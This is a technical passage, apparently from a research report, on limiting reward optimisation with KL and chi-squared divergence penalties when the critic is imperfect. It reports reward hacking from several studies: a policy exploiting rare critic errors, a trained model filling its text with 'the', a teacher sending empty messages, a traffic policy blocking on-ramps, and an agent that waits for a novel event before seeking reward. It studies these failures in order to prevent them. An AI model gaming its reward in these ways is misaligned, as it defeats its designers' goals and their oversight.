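because different versions of true quality can fit the same critic equally well. For a small ε, this limit is much lower than what best-of-n achieves, so there is room for a better method.

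Best-of-n nearly reaches the limit when π\* has no very large probability ratios. If the largest ratio is C_max, slightly more than C_max samples are enough to bring the regret to about ε·√C_max. This applies to questions with right and wrong answers, where the ideal policy drops the wrong answers and multiplies the probability of each correct one by the same factor.

### Chi-squared regularisation

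The better method replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty:

maximise E_π[v] − (β/2)·χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

(Here one unit of chi-squared divergence costs β/2, so values of β aren't comparable with the temperature of a KL tilt.) Setting the derivative to zero, as for the tilt, gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (v(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability ratio is a straight line above a threshold score and zero below it. Training on advantages with the negative ones set to zero, as one of the robotics methods in the previous section does, aims at this same policy for one particular β.

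To see why the penalty works, compare this policy π with any π\*. Because π maximises the objective, its critic score can be lower than that of π\* by at most (β/2)·[C(π\*) − C(π)]. The critic may underrate π\* by up to ε·√C(π\*) and overrate π by up to ε·√C(π). Adding these up,

regret ≤ ε·√C(π\*) + (β/2)·C(π\*) + [ ε·√C(π) − (β/2)·C(π) ]

The bracketed term is the possible loss from over-optimisation. The amount by which the critic can overrate π grows with the square root of C(π), but the penalty grows linearly with C(π), so the penalty eventually outgrows the overrating and the bracket never exceeds ε²/(2β). With β = ε/√C(π\*), the full bound is 2ε·√C(π\*), which is within a constant factor of the limit for any method.

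The same argument doesn't work for a KL penalty, because √C(π) can grow exponentially while the KL divergence grows slowly. Huang and colleagues note that for some problems no temperature gives a KL tilt this guarantee. A KL limit of 2 nats lets the probability of the one-in-a-million event from the earlier section rise to 18%. Capping the coverage coefficient at 9.8, the most that best-of-19 can produce, instead limits that probability to √(9.8 × 10⁻⁶), or 0.3%.

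#### Sampling from the regularised policy

The probability ratio of the chi-squared policy is at most about R/β when scores span a range R, while for a KL tilt it can approach exp(R/β). This makes the chi-squared policy practical to sample from. Huang and colleagues call their procedure inference-time pessimism:

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy, score them, and find the λ at which the average of max(0, (v − λ)/β) over the sample is 1.
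2. Go through a second batch of N answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(0, (v − λ)/β).
3. Return the first accepted answer, or one further random answer if none is accepted.

Approximating the chi-squared policy takes somewhat more than R/β samples. Extra samples improve the approximation without strengthening the selection, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, though actual performance can still decline if it starts out better than the guarantee. In best-of-n, by contrast, the number of samples determines both the amount of computation and the strength of selection.

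Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on several sets of questions. These are the results for Phi-3-Mini, as percentage changes in accuracy from the base model, with critics in order of size:

| Critic | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
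| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Chi-squared regularisation's clear gain over best-of-n is with the weakest critic on GSM8K. Many of the other differences aren't statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the tasks, because their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is already near-optimal when answers are either right or wrong. The comparison also favours chi-squared regularisation, because it uses the best β for each case but keeps n at 8,192. With the weakest critic on GSM8K, even keeping the base model's answers would have beaten best-of-8,192. The experiments are good evidence that chi-squared regularisation prevents a collapse at large n, but weak evidence that it beats best-of-n with a tuned n.

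### Softer selection

Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of soft best-of-n at temperature β, measured against the policy that always gives the best possible answer. In this report's notation, with quality and scores between 0 and R, the bound is

√ε_β · (√C_v + √C_true) + 2R·√( ½·ln(1 + (C_v − 1)/n) ) + β·ln C_true

C_v is 1 divided by the reference probability of the answers the critic scores highest, and C_true is 1 divided by the reference probability of the truly best answers. The error measure is ε_β = β·ln E_{π_ref}[exp((v − true quality)²/β)], which gives large errors more weight as the temperature β falls. At a high temperature it is close to the mean squared error ε², and as the temperature approaches zero it approaches the largest squared error on any answer.

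As the temperature rises, the first term therefore falls and the last term grows. For some critics the bound is lowest at an intermediate temperature, which supports softening the selection when the critic is unreliable. For a perfect critic the first term is zero and ordinary best-of-n has the better bound.

As n grows, this bound stays finite, while the one from Huang and colleagues keeps growing. The two results are compatible because regret can't exceed R, and because Aminian and colleagues assume a limit on the worst error, which is a much stronger requirement than a small average error. Their bound is also loose. With unlimited samples, best-of-n returns the answer the critic scores highest, which is worse than the best answer by at most twice the largest error. The bound multiplies that error by √C_v + √C_true, which is never below 2 and usually far above it. If 1% of answers are worthless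 but get a perfect score, the bound exceeds 10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their bound on KL is more useful for setting a limit. Soft best-of-n diverges from the reference policy by at most

ln( n / [1 + (n−1)·exp(−R/β)] )

For scores in a range of 1, 16 candidates and β = 1, this bound is 0.90 nats, about half the 1.84 nats for ordinary best-of-16. At low temperatures, the ordinary formula gives the tighter bound.

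Aminian and colleagues also ran a small test with a 1-billion-parameter model on prompts meant to expose safety failures, using a language model judge to measure true quality. With a weak critic, best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline.

### Setting a limit in practice

No formula in this section gives a safe number of nats from the critic alone. The critic's error on held-out data from the reference policy is an estimate of ε, but the damage from selection also depends on where in the ranking the errors lie. What the results support is a calibration for each combination of method, critic and reference policy:

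1. Run the method at several strengths, such as n = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. For a trained policy, save checkpoints at roughly equal steps in the square root of the measured KL.
2. At each strength, collect answers to the same set of prompts and have people, or another trusted source that had no part in training the critic, judge their quality.
3. Plot quality against the square root of KL, and fit the curve for the method in use. If the points rise again after falling, rely on the points and not on the fit.
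4. Set the limit below the estimated peak. Half the peak's KL keeps about nine-tenths of the gain on either of the fitted curves.
5. Look at groups of prompts separately, because the average can still be rising while quality on some kinds of prompt is already falling.
6. Repeat the calibration when the critic, the reference policy or the mix of prompts changes.

Judging answers takes the most effort, so the choice of which answers to label matters. A random sample from the reference policy contains few of the high-scoring answers that strong selection would return. With 1,000 randomly chosen, labelled answers, the effective sample size for estimating best-of-64 quality is about 31, since the effective share is (2n−1)/n². Labelling the answers selected at each strength gives every label full weight in the estimate, but requires generating more answers.

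Locating the peak precisely takes many labels. If the largest possible gain is half a standard deviation of true quality, the best-of-n curve drops by only 0.09 standard deviations between its peak and twice the peak's KL. Detecting that drop at two standard errors takes about 1,100 independent labels at each of the two strengths, though judging both strengths on the same prompts can reduce the number. A few hundred labels per strength are usually enough to detect a serious decline, and misplacing the peak by a factor of two in KL loses little true quality because the curve is so flat near its top.

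For best-of-n, the calibration result is best recorded as a value of n, because the usual KL formula can overstate the true divergence on prompts with short or tied answers. For a trained policy, the result is a KL measured from samples, and it applies only to the training method that produced the policy.

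## Failures that fit within a small KL budget

A policy can stay within a small fraction of a nat of its reference and still get its high score from the critic's errors. This can happen if the critic overrates a few very rare outputs by enormous amounts. A small divergence also gives little assurance of good behaviour if the reference policy only approximates the people whose behaviour the designers trust, because the reference may give some probability to things those people would never do.

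### Enormous scores at almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the critic's score as true quality plus an error. An infinite Z already implies that heavy-tailed scores let the average rise without limit at any KL budget above zero. Their proof shows what such a policy looks like:

1. Choose a high score t and a number c below it.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions.
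3. Scale down all other outputs to make room.

The favoured outputs score more than t on average, so they contribute more than (c/t)·t = c to the average score. If F(t) is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/F(t))

With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

For example, suppose scores start at 1, F(t) = 1/t³, and c = 10. The last column uses the earlier square-root bound to show how far average true quality could move in either direction if quality is sub-Gaussian with constant 1.

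| t | Reference probability of scoring above t | New probability | Gain in average score | KL (nats) | Largest change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the critic's score rises by 15 points, but true quality can't have changed by more than 0.02. A larger c gives a larger gain in score, and the divergence still approaches zero as t grows. With an exponential tail, ln(1/F(t)) equals t, so the same procedure produces a divergence of about c nats at any threshold.

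The result also covers policies that write one token at a time, because the critic scores only the finished text and every distribution over finished texts corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities.

#### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem shows that these policies exist, not that an algorithm will reach them. In the second row of the table, the reference policy produces a suitable output once in a billion answers. Kwa and colleagues themselves think that under an ordinary KL penalty, score and divergence will more likely rise together, and quality may rise too.

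They worry more about a fixed KL cap, or a controller that holds the divergence at a target. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Exploiting larger errors increases the KL divergence, so under a cap the policy has to reduce the divergence elsewhere. Once exploitation supplies most of the average score, exploiting errors 10% less often would lower the score by nearly 10%, while letting the quality of ordinary answers fall back to the reference level would lower it very little.

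They also produced the effect deliberately by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. The reward was a reward model's score, which they treated as true quality, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the penalty towards a KL target of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but contained rather more uses of "the" than usual. Later the model filled its answers with the word, and the critic's score passed a billion. The controller didn't enforce the target as a limit, so the run isn't evidence that all this happened within 0.5 nats. The researchers add that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

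### Light-tailed errors and independence

The paper has a more encouraging theorem for light tails. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the tilted policy grows without limit as the temperature falls. The printed proof is circular, because one of its terms is the very limit in question, but a direct argument is short. The tilt multiplies each output's probability by

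exp((quality + error)/β) = exp(quality/β) · exp(error/β)

If quality and the critic's error are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of quality, so quality rises exactly as it would if the critic had no error. The earlier case of Gaussian quality and noise is an example.

This argument requires Z to be finite at every temperature, so both tails have to be lighter than every exponential. The theorem asks only for tails that aren't heavy, which is too weak. Suppose quality is a standard Gaussian and the error is exponential with mean 1. The tilt then exists only for β above 1, and quality gains 1/β, which is always less than a point. At β = 1.01, the average error has risen by 100 points and quality by 0.99. (That takes about 96 nats, so it isn't a failure at small KL.)

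The effect of a threshold filter also depends on the error's tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the outputs that pass returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and quality is unbounded, average quality grows without limit. But in the heavy-tailed case, a filter needs many nats to fail. In the example with F(t) = 1/t³, keeping only scores above 1,000 requires 20.7 nats, compared with 0.15 for the policy in the table.

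They also simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. The standard deviation was 2 for quality and, in most cases, 1 for the error. With Gaussian errors, quality rose throughout. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. By the usual formula, those values of n correspond to a KL divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats, which ordinary systems can reach.

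#### How dependence breaks the guarantee

The weakest premise of the encouraging theorem is that a critic's errors are independent of quality. They probably aren't, since the features that cause them, such as length or a confident tone, also affect how good an answer is. The theorem's conclusion can fail even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is a standard Gaussian, and the critic is exact except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where it makes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2. A score above 5 is then nearly 20,000 times as likely to come from a mediocre output with a large positive error as from an output whose quality is above 5.

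Average quality approaches 1 as the threshold rises, not 0 as they state, because outputs at the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors than the others to pass the threshold. The example still refutes the general claim, since the gain stops at one point however high the threshold. It becomes more worrying if the critic is noisy only for outputs with quality between −2 and −1. Average quality then eventually falls to −1, well below the reference policy's average of 0, even though the errors are light-tailed and unbiased at every level of quality.

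The same reasoning may explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment, even if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation, but they don't rule out that the reward models in that experiment had heavy-tailed errors while the open reward models they measured do not.

### The tails of two reward models

To see which theorem might apply in practice, they examined two openly available reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly Gaussian, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the most relevant because a real reference policy writes sentences,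 not random tokens.

Sampling says little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring texts directly, with an algorithm that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Its best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. But Llama gives that text a log probability of −1,339.7. Suppose a policy behaves like Llama 99% of the time and produces this text the other 1%:

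- KL ≈ 0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats
- gain in average score = 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) = 0.026

This is a very small gain for the divergence. For Gaussian scores, a tilt with the same divergence would raise the score by more than five standard deviations. A KL-penalised policy becomes likely to produce a text roughly when the text's extra score exceeds β times its improbability in nats, so here β would have to be below about 0.002.

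The texts the search found are reassuring, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A model with a limited input length has a highest score, so its scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The practical concern is that some texts could get scores that are large compared with their negative log probability, and the search found no clear sign of this in the two models. Light-tailed scores also make heavy-tailed error unlikely, but they don't rule it out, because error and true quality could in principle cancel at the extremes.

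### Bounded scores and rankings

Limiting the critic's scores to a fixed range prevents unlimited gains at vanishing KL. If the range is 1 point, the square-root bound allows a gain of at most 0.1 points at 0.02 nats. The limit has to apply to each output's score. Kwa and colleagues point out that passing only the average score through a bounded function encourages this failure. Very large averages then add almost no benefit, so the policy does best by cutting its divergence towards zero while a few extreme outputs keep the average high.

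Ranking goes further by ignoring the size of the errors altogether. The policy in the second row of the table makes some outputs ten million times as likely as before. Best-of-16 can't multiply any probability by more than 16, so those outputs would appear at most 16 times in a billion answers and add about 0.00002 points to the average score.

However, neither change corrects a critic that ranks bad outputs at the top. The 18% worst case for a one-in-a-million event at 2 nats came from a critic whose scores were already bounded, since they were all 0 or 1. Bounding can also misrepresent the goal when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to account for very large gains and losses if its designers clipped its profits.

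### An imitator as the reference policy

Designers use a KL limit because they lack a perfect critic, which would eliminate these problems. They rely on the reference policy to be safe. For a language model, that policy is a network trained to predict what people write, and Cohen and colleagues argue that the prediction step weakens the protection.

Training an imitator on trusted people's behaviour makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and the limit on the optimised policy keeps KL(optimised ‖ imitator) small. A small KL(optimised ‖ people) would show safety, but KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so this divergence can be infinite when the other two are tiny. Suppose the people never take some harmful action, the imitator takes it once in a thousand times, and the optimised policy takes it once in a hundred. Then KL(people ‖ imitator) is 0.001 nats and KL(optimised ‖ imitator) is 0.014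 nats, but KL(optimised ‖ people) is infinite.

A careful imitator that has only seen how people act in other situations should be uncertain what they would do in an unfamiliar one, so it leaves some probability on actions nobody takes. The critic can then reward those actions, and the optimised policy can make them common. Cohen and colleagues add that an imitator that favours simple explanations is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour, and that "do whatever earns the most reward" is simple to describe.

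#### The theorem on unprecedented events

Their formal version uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives an explanation of L bits a prior weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now. For any level of expected reward v below the maximum, the theorem says that some policy exceeds v while its total divergence from the imitator, over all its remaining actions, is at most about

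0.69 · [ K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d ] nats

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. U is the reward function, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good plan. (The factor of 0.69, or ln 2, comes from the proof; the bound in the theorem itself is about twice as loose.)

The proof pairs every explanation of the people's behaviour with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the twins together keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the weight. Because E has never occurred, each twin has predicted all the data as well as the original explanation, so no amount of data can reduce this share. After E occurs, the optimised policy can follow the twins indefinitely while adding at most 0.69Δ nats to the KL divergence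 in total.

The argument depends on E being new. If E had happened several times in the data and people had carried on normally, the twins would have predicted wrongly and lost their weight. Cohen and colleagues point out that simple new events never run out. The trillionth step of a long history is an example. Their second result is that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can wait for such an event without using any of its budget by behaving like the imitator until then. More training data therefore makes a given budget safer only very slowly.

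How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ and on the period the budget covers. If describing the switch took 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes of code, the bound would be 693 nats. That is far above the 8 or 10 nats an engineer might allow for one answer, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the failure there. But an agent allowed an average of 0.001 nats per token can use 1,000 nats over a million tokens, and it need not spread them evenly. The theorem also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous, which seems plausible for an agent that could take control of its own reward but not for most narrow tasks.

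### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by having the language model Mixtral 8x7B write conversations between a teacher and a student. They used reinforcement learning to train only the teacher, with the unmodified Mixtral as its reference policy. After each student reply, a sentiment model rated how positive the reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

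The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat of divergence, but a low penalty stopped mattering once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, and a high one prevented it from learning anything. They then built a cap into the network that kept the total divergence over a conversation within 10 or 20 nats.

In both cases the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student often replied with nothing too, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Because empty messages use hardly any tokens, the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, since Mixtral is already likely to produce more empty lines after several of them. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns.

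GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 85% | Mixtral, 71% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82% | 10-nat, 86% |

Doubling the conversation's length at the same total budget halved the average divergence per token, but silence stayed about as common with 10 nats and became more common with 20. This supports the researchers' advice to think in total nats rather than nats per token. An average of 10 nats over 256 tokens sounds very strict when expressed as 0.04 nats per token.

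The experiment is weaker evidence about imitation. Ten nats are enough to make a behaviour that occurs in one conversation out of 22,000 occur in every one. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, and infer that Mixtral overstates how often people do this. But they didn't measure the true rate. If real transcripts contain enough blank lines, a flawed critic could have led to silence even with a perfect imitator. Nothing unprecedented triggered the silence, either. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple, and in the abstract of their peer-reviewed 2025 version they describe present systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

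### Overconfident imitators

Trained networks may differ a great deal from an ideal reasoner such as Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction ignores running time, so it gives real weight to short programs that would take longer than the age of the universe to run, while a network has a fixed amount of computation for each token. A network's predictions may also be far more confident.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained Gaussian policies to imitate experts in simulated robotics tasks. The policies' predicted variance shrank towards zero away from the demonstrations, where they should have become less certain. For two Gaussian policies with equal standard deviation s and means that differ by m, the KL divergence is m²/(2s²). A difference of 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of half a nat if s is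 0.1, but 50 nats if s is 0.01. When an imitator is overconfident in unfamiliar states, almost any departure from it there produces a very large KL divergence.

A reference policy that is confident in unfamiliar situations blocks the low-KL amplification that Cohen and colleagues describe, but it doesn't make the learned policy safe. The penalty pulls the learned policy towards a confident guess about a situation the experts never met, and the guess may be poor. Rudner and colleagues also found that the penalty's gradients became large enough to disrupt training. Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. It clearly improved learning, but did so by restoring the uncertainty that an optimiser could exploit.

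These results come from continuous control, and a language model choosing among tokens may behave differently. The teacher experiment suggests that Mixtral, at least, assigns odd behaviour enough probability that a policy can adopt it within a KL budget of 10 nats.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it has observed, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

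Suppose two models remain plausible. One gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the other gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that found the models equally likely would take C 5% of the time, even if the first model were correct.

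If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. The log ratios measured from the imitator are then at least as large as those measured from the people, and

KL(π ‖ people) ≤ KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator)

If the true model was among the candidates from the start, a wide enough set of candidate models contains it at every step with high probability. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then also a limit relative to the people it imitates, so the policy still cannot do anything they would never do.

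The guarantee requires someone to be available to answer questions, and a wider set of models leads to more disagreement among them and so more questions. The probability of asking falls to zero over time, since the sum of its cubes is finite, but it can fall slowly. If it fell as t^(−0.4), for example, the system would ask about 6,600 questions in its first million steps. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the method. An ensemble of networks is the obvious candidate, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might fail to account for the same possibility.

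Cohen and colleagues also accept that a system tied to human behaviour gives up some of what a superhuman one could do. In an online discussion of their work, one commenter's main objection was that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that wherever past rewards are a good guide to new situations, past behaviour probably is as well. The objection seems stronger for goals with clear tests, because people can recognise a cure for malaria even if finding it took steps that no person would have thought of.

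Another suggestion in the discussion was to measure KL at several scales, comparing summaries of conversations as well as their tokens. By the data processing inequality, divergence from the same imitator can't be larger when measured on summaries than on the full text, so the idea could help only if the summaries had a separate reference, such as summaries of real conversations.

### Penalising divergence over visited states

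In tasks with many steps, a policy can also change its actions only slightly at each step and end up in very different circumstances. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show this with a simulated diabetes patient. If a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They propose penalising differences between the policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted.

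They also replace KL with chi-squared divergence, for reasons close to those behind the chi-squared penalty discussed for best-of-n. Let r be the correlation between the critic's score and true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ critic's gain − √((1−r²)·χ²) ]

where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. To prove this, subtract r times the standardised true reward from the standardised score. The difference has variance 1−r² under the reference policy, so the earlier chi-squared limit on gains caps the rise in its average at √((1−r²)·χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

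With a correlation of r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a policy is sure to improve true reward if its score rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The largest possible rise at that divergence is 1 standard deviation, which guarantees a true gain of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.3, the guaranteed gain would be at most 0.15.

Comparing visited states addresses the gradual drift in the insulin example, but it doesn't help against enormous errors, because Kwa and colleagues note that their heavy-tail result also applies to KL over visited states. Chi-squared divergence does help against those errors, as long as the score's variance is finite. In the example with F(t) = 1/t³, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats down the table while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million.

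#### Experiments in five environments

Nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to predict which policy produced a given state and action. They convert its output into an estimated probability ratio and subtract a penalty based on that ratio from the reward.

They tested the method on critics with known faults. In a traffic simulation, the critic rewarded average speed, and an unrestricted policy learned to block motorway on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. In a pandemic simulation, the critic left out the political cost of restrictions, and in the diabetes task it put too much weight on the price of insulin. For a language model, a small reward model served as the critic and a larger one as the true reward. In the fifth task, a toy garden, a robot could stand in a sprinkler and make all the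 plants appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, visited states and actions | Chi-squared, visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
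| Garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its reference. Penalising actions prevented the collapse but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and diabetes tasks, and switching that penalty from KL to chi-squared changed little in any of the four simulations. Most of the improvement in the diabetes task came from comparing visited states. In the garden task, most of the gain came from combining this comparison with chi-squared divergence. The language model answers a single prompt that its policy can't influence, so comparing visited states adds nothing. Its small gain from chi-squared divergence is within the variation between runs.

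These figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't identify that strength. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters more in practice. Their theory also suggests a strength, the standard deviation of the critic's score times √(1−r²), but using it requires an estimate of r.

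That estimate is vulnerable to the rare errors described at the start of this section. If the critic overrates one output in a million by 1,000 points, this adds about 1 to the variance of its error, enough to lower the correlation substantially when true reward also has a variance of 1. A sample of 10,000 outputs would miss that error 99% of the time, and the measured correlation would be too high. Even when r is known, the bound may be useless. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy improves both the score and the true reward, but the bound never guarantees a gain above zero.
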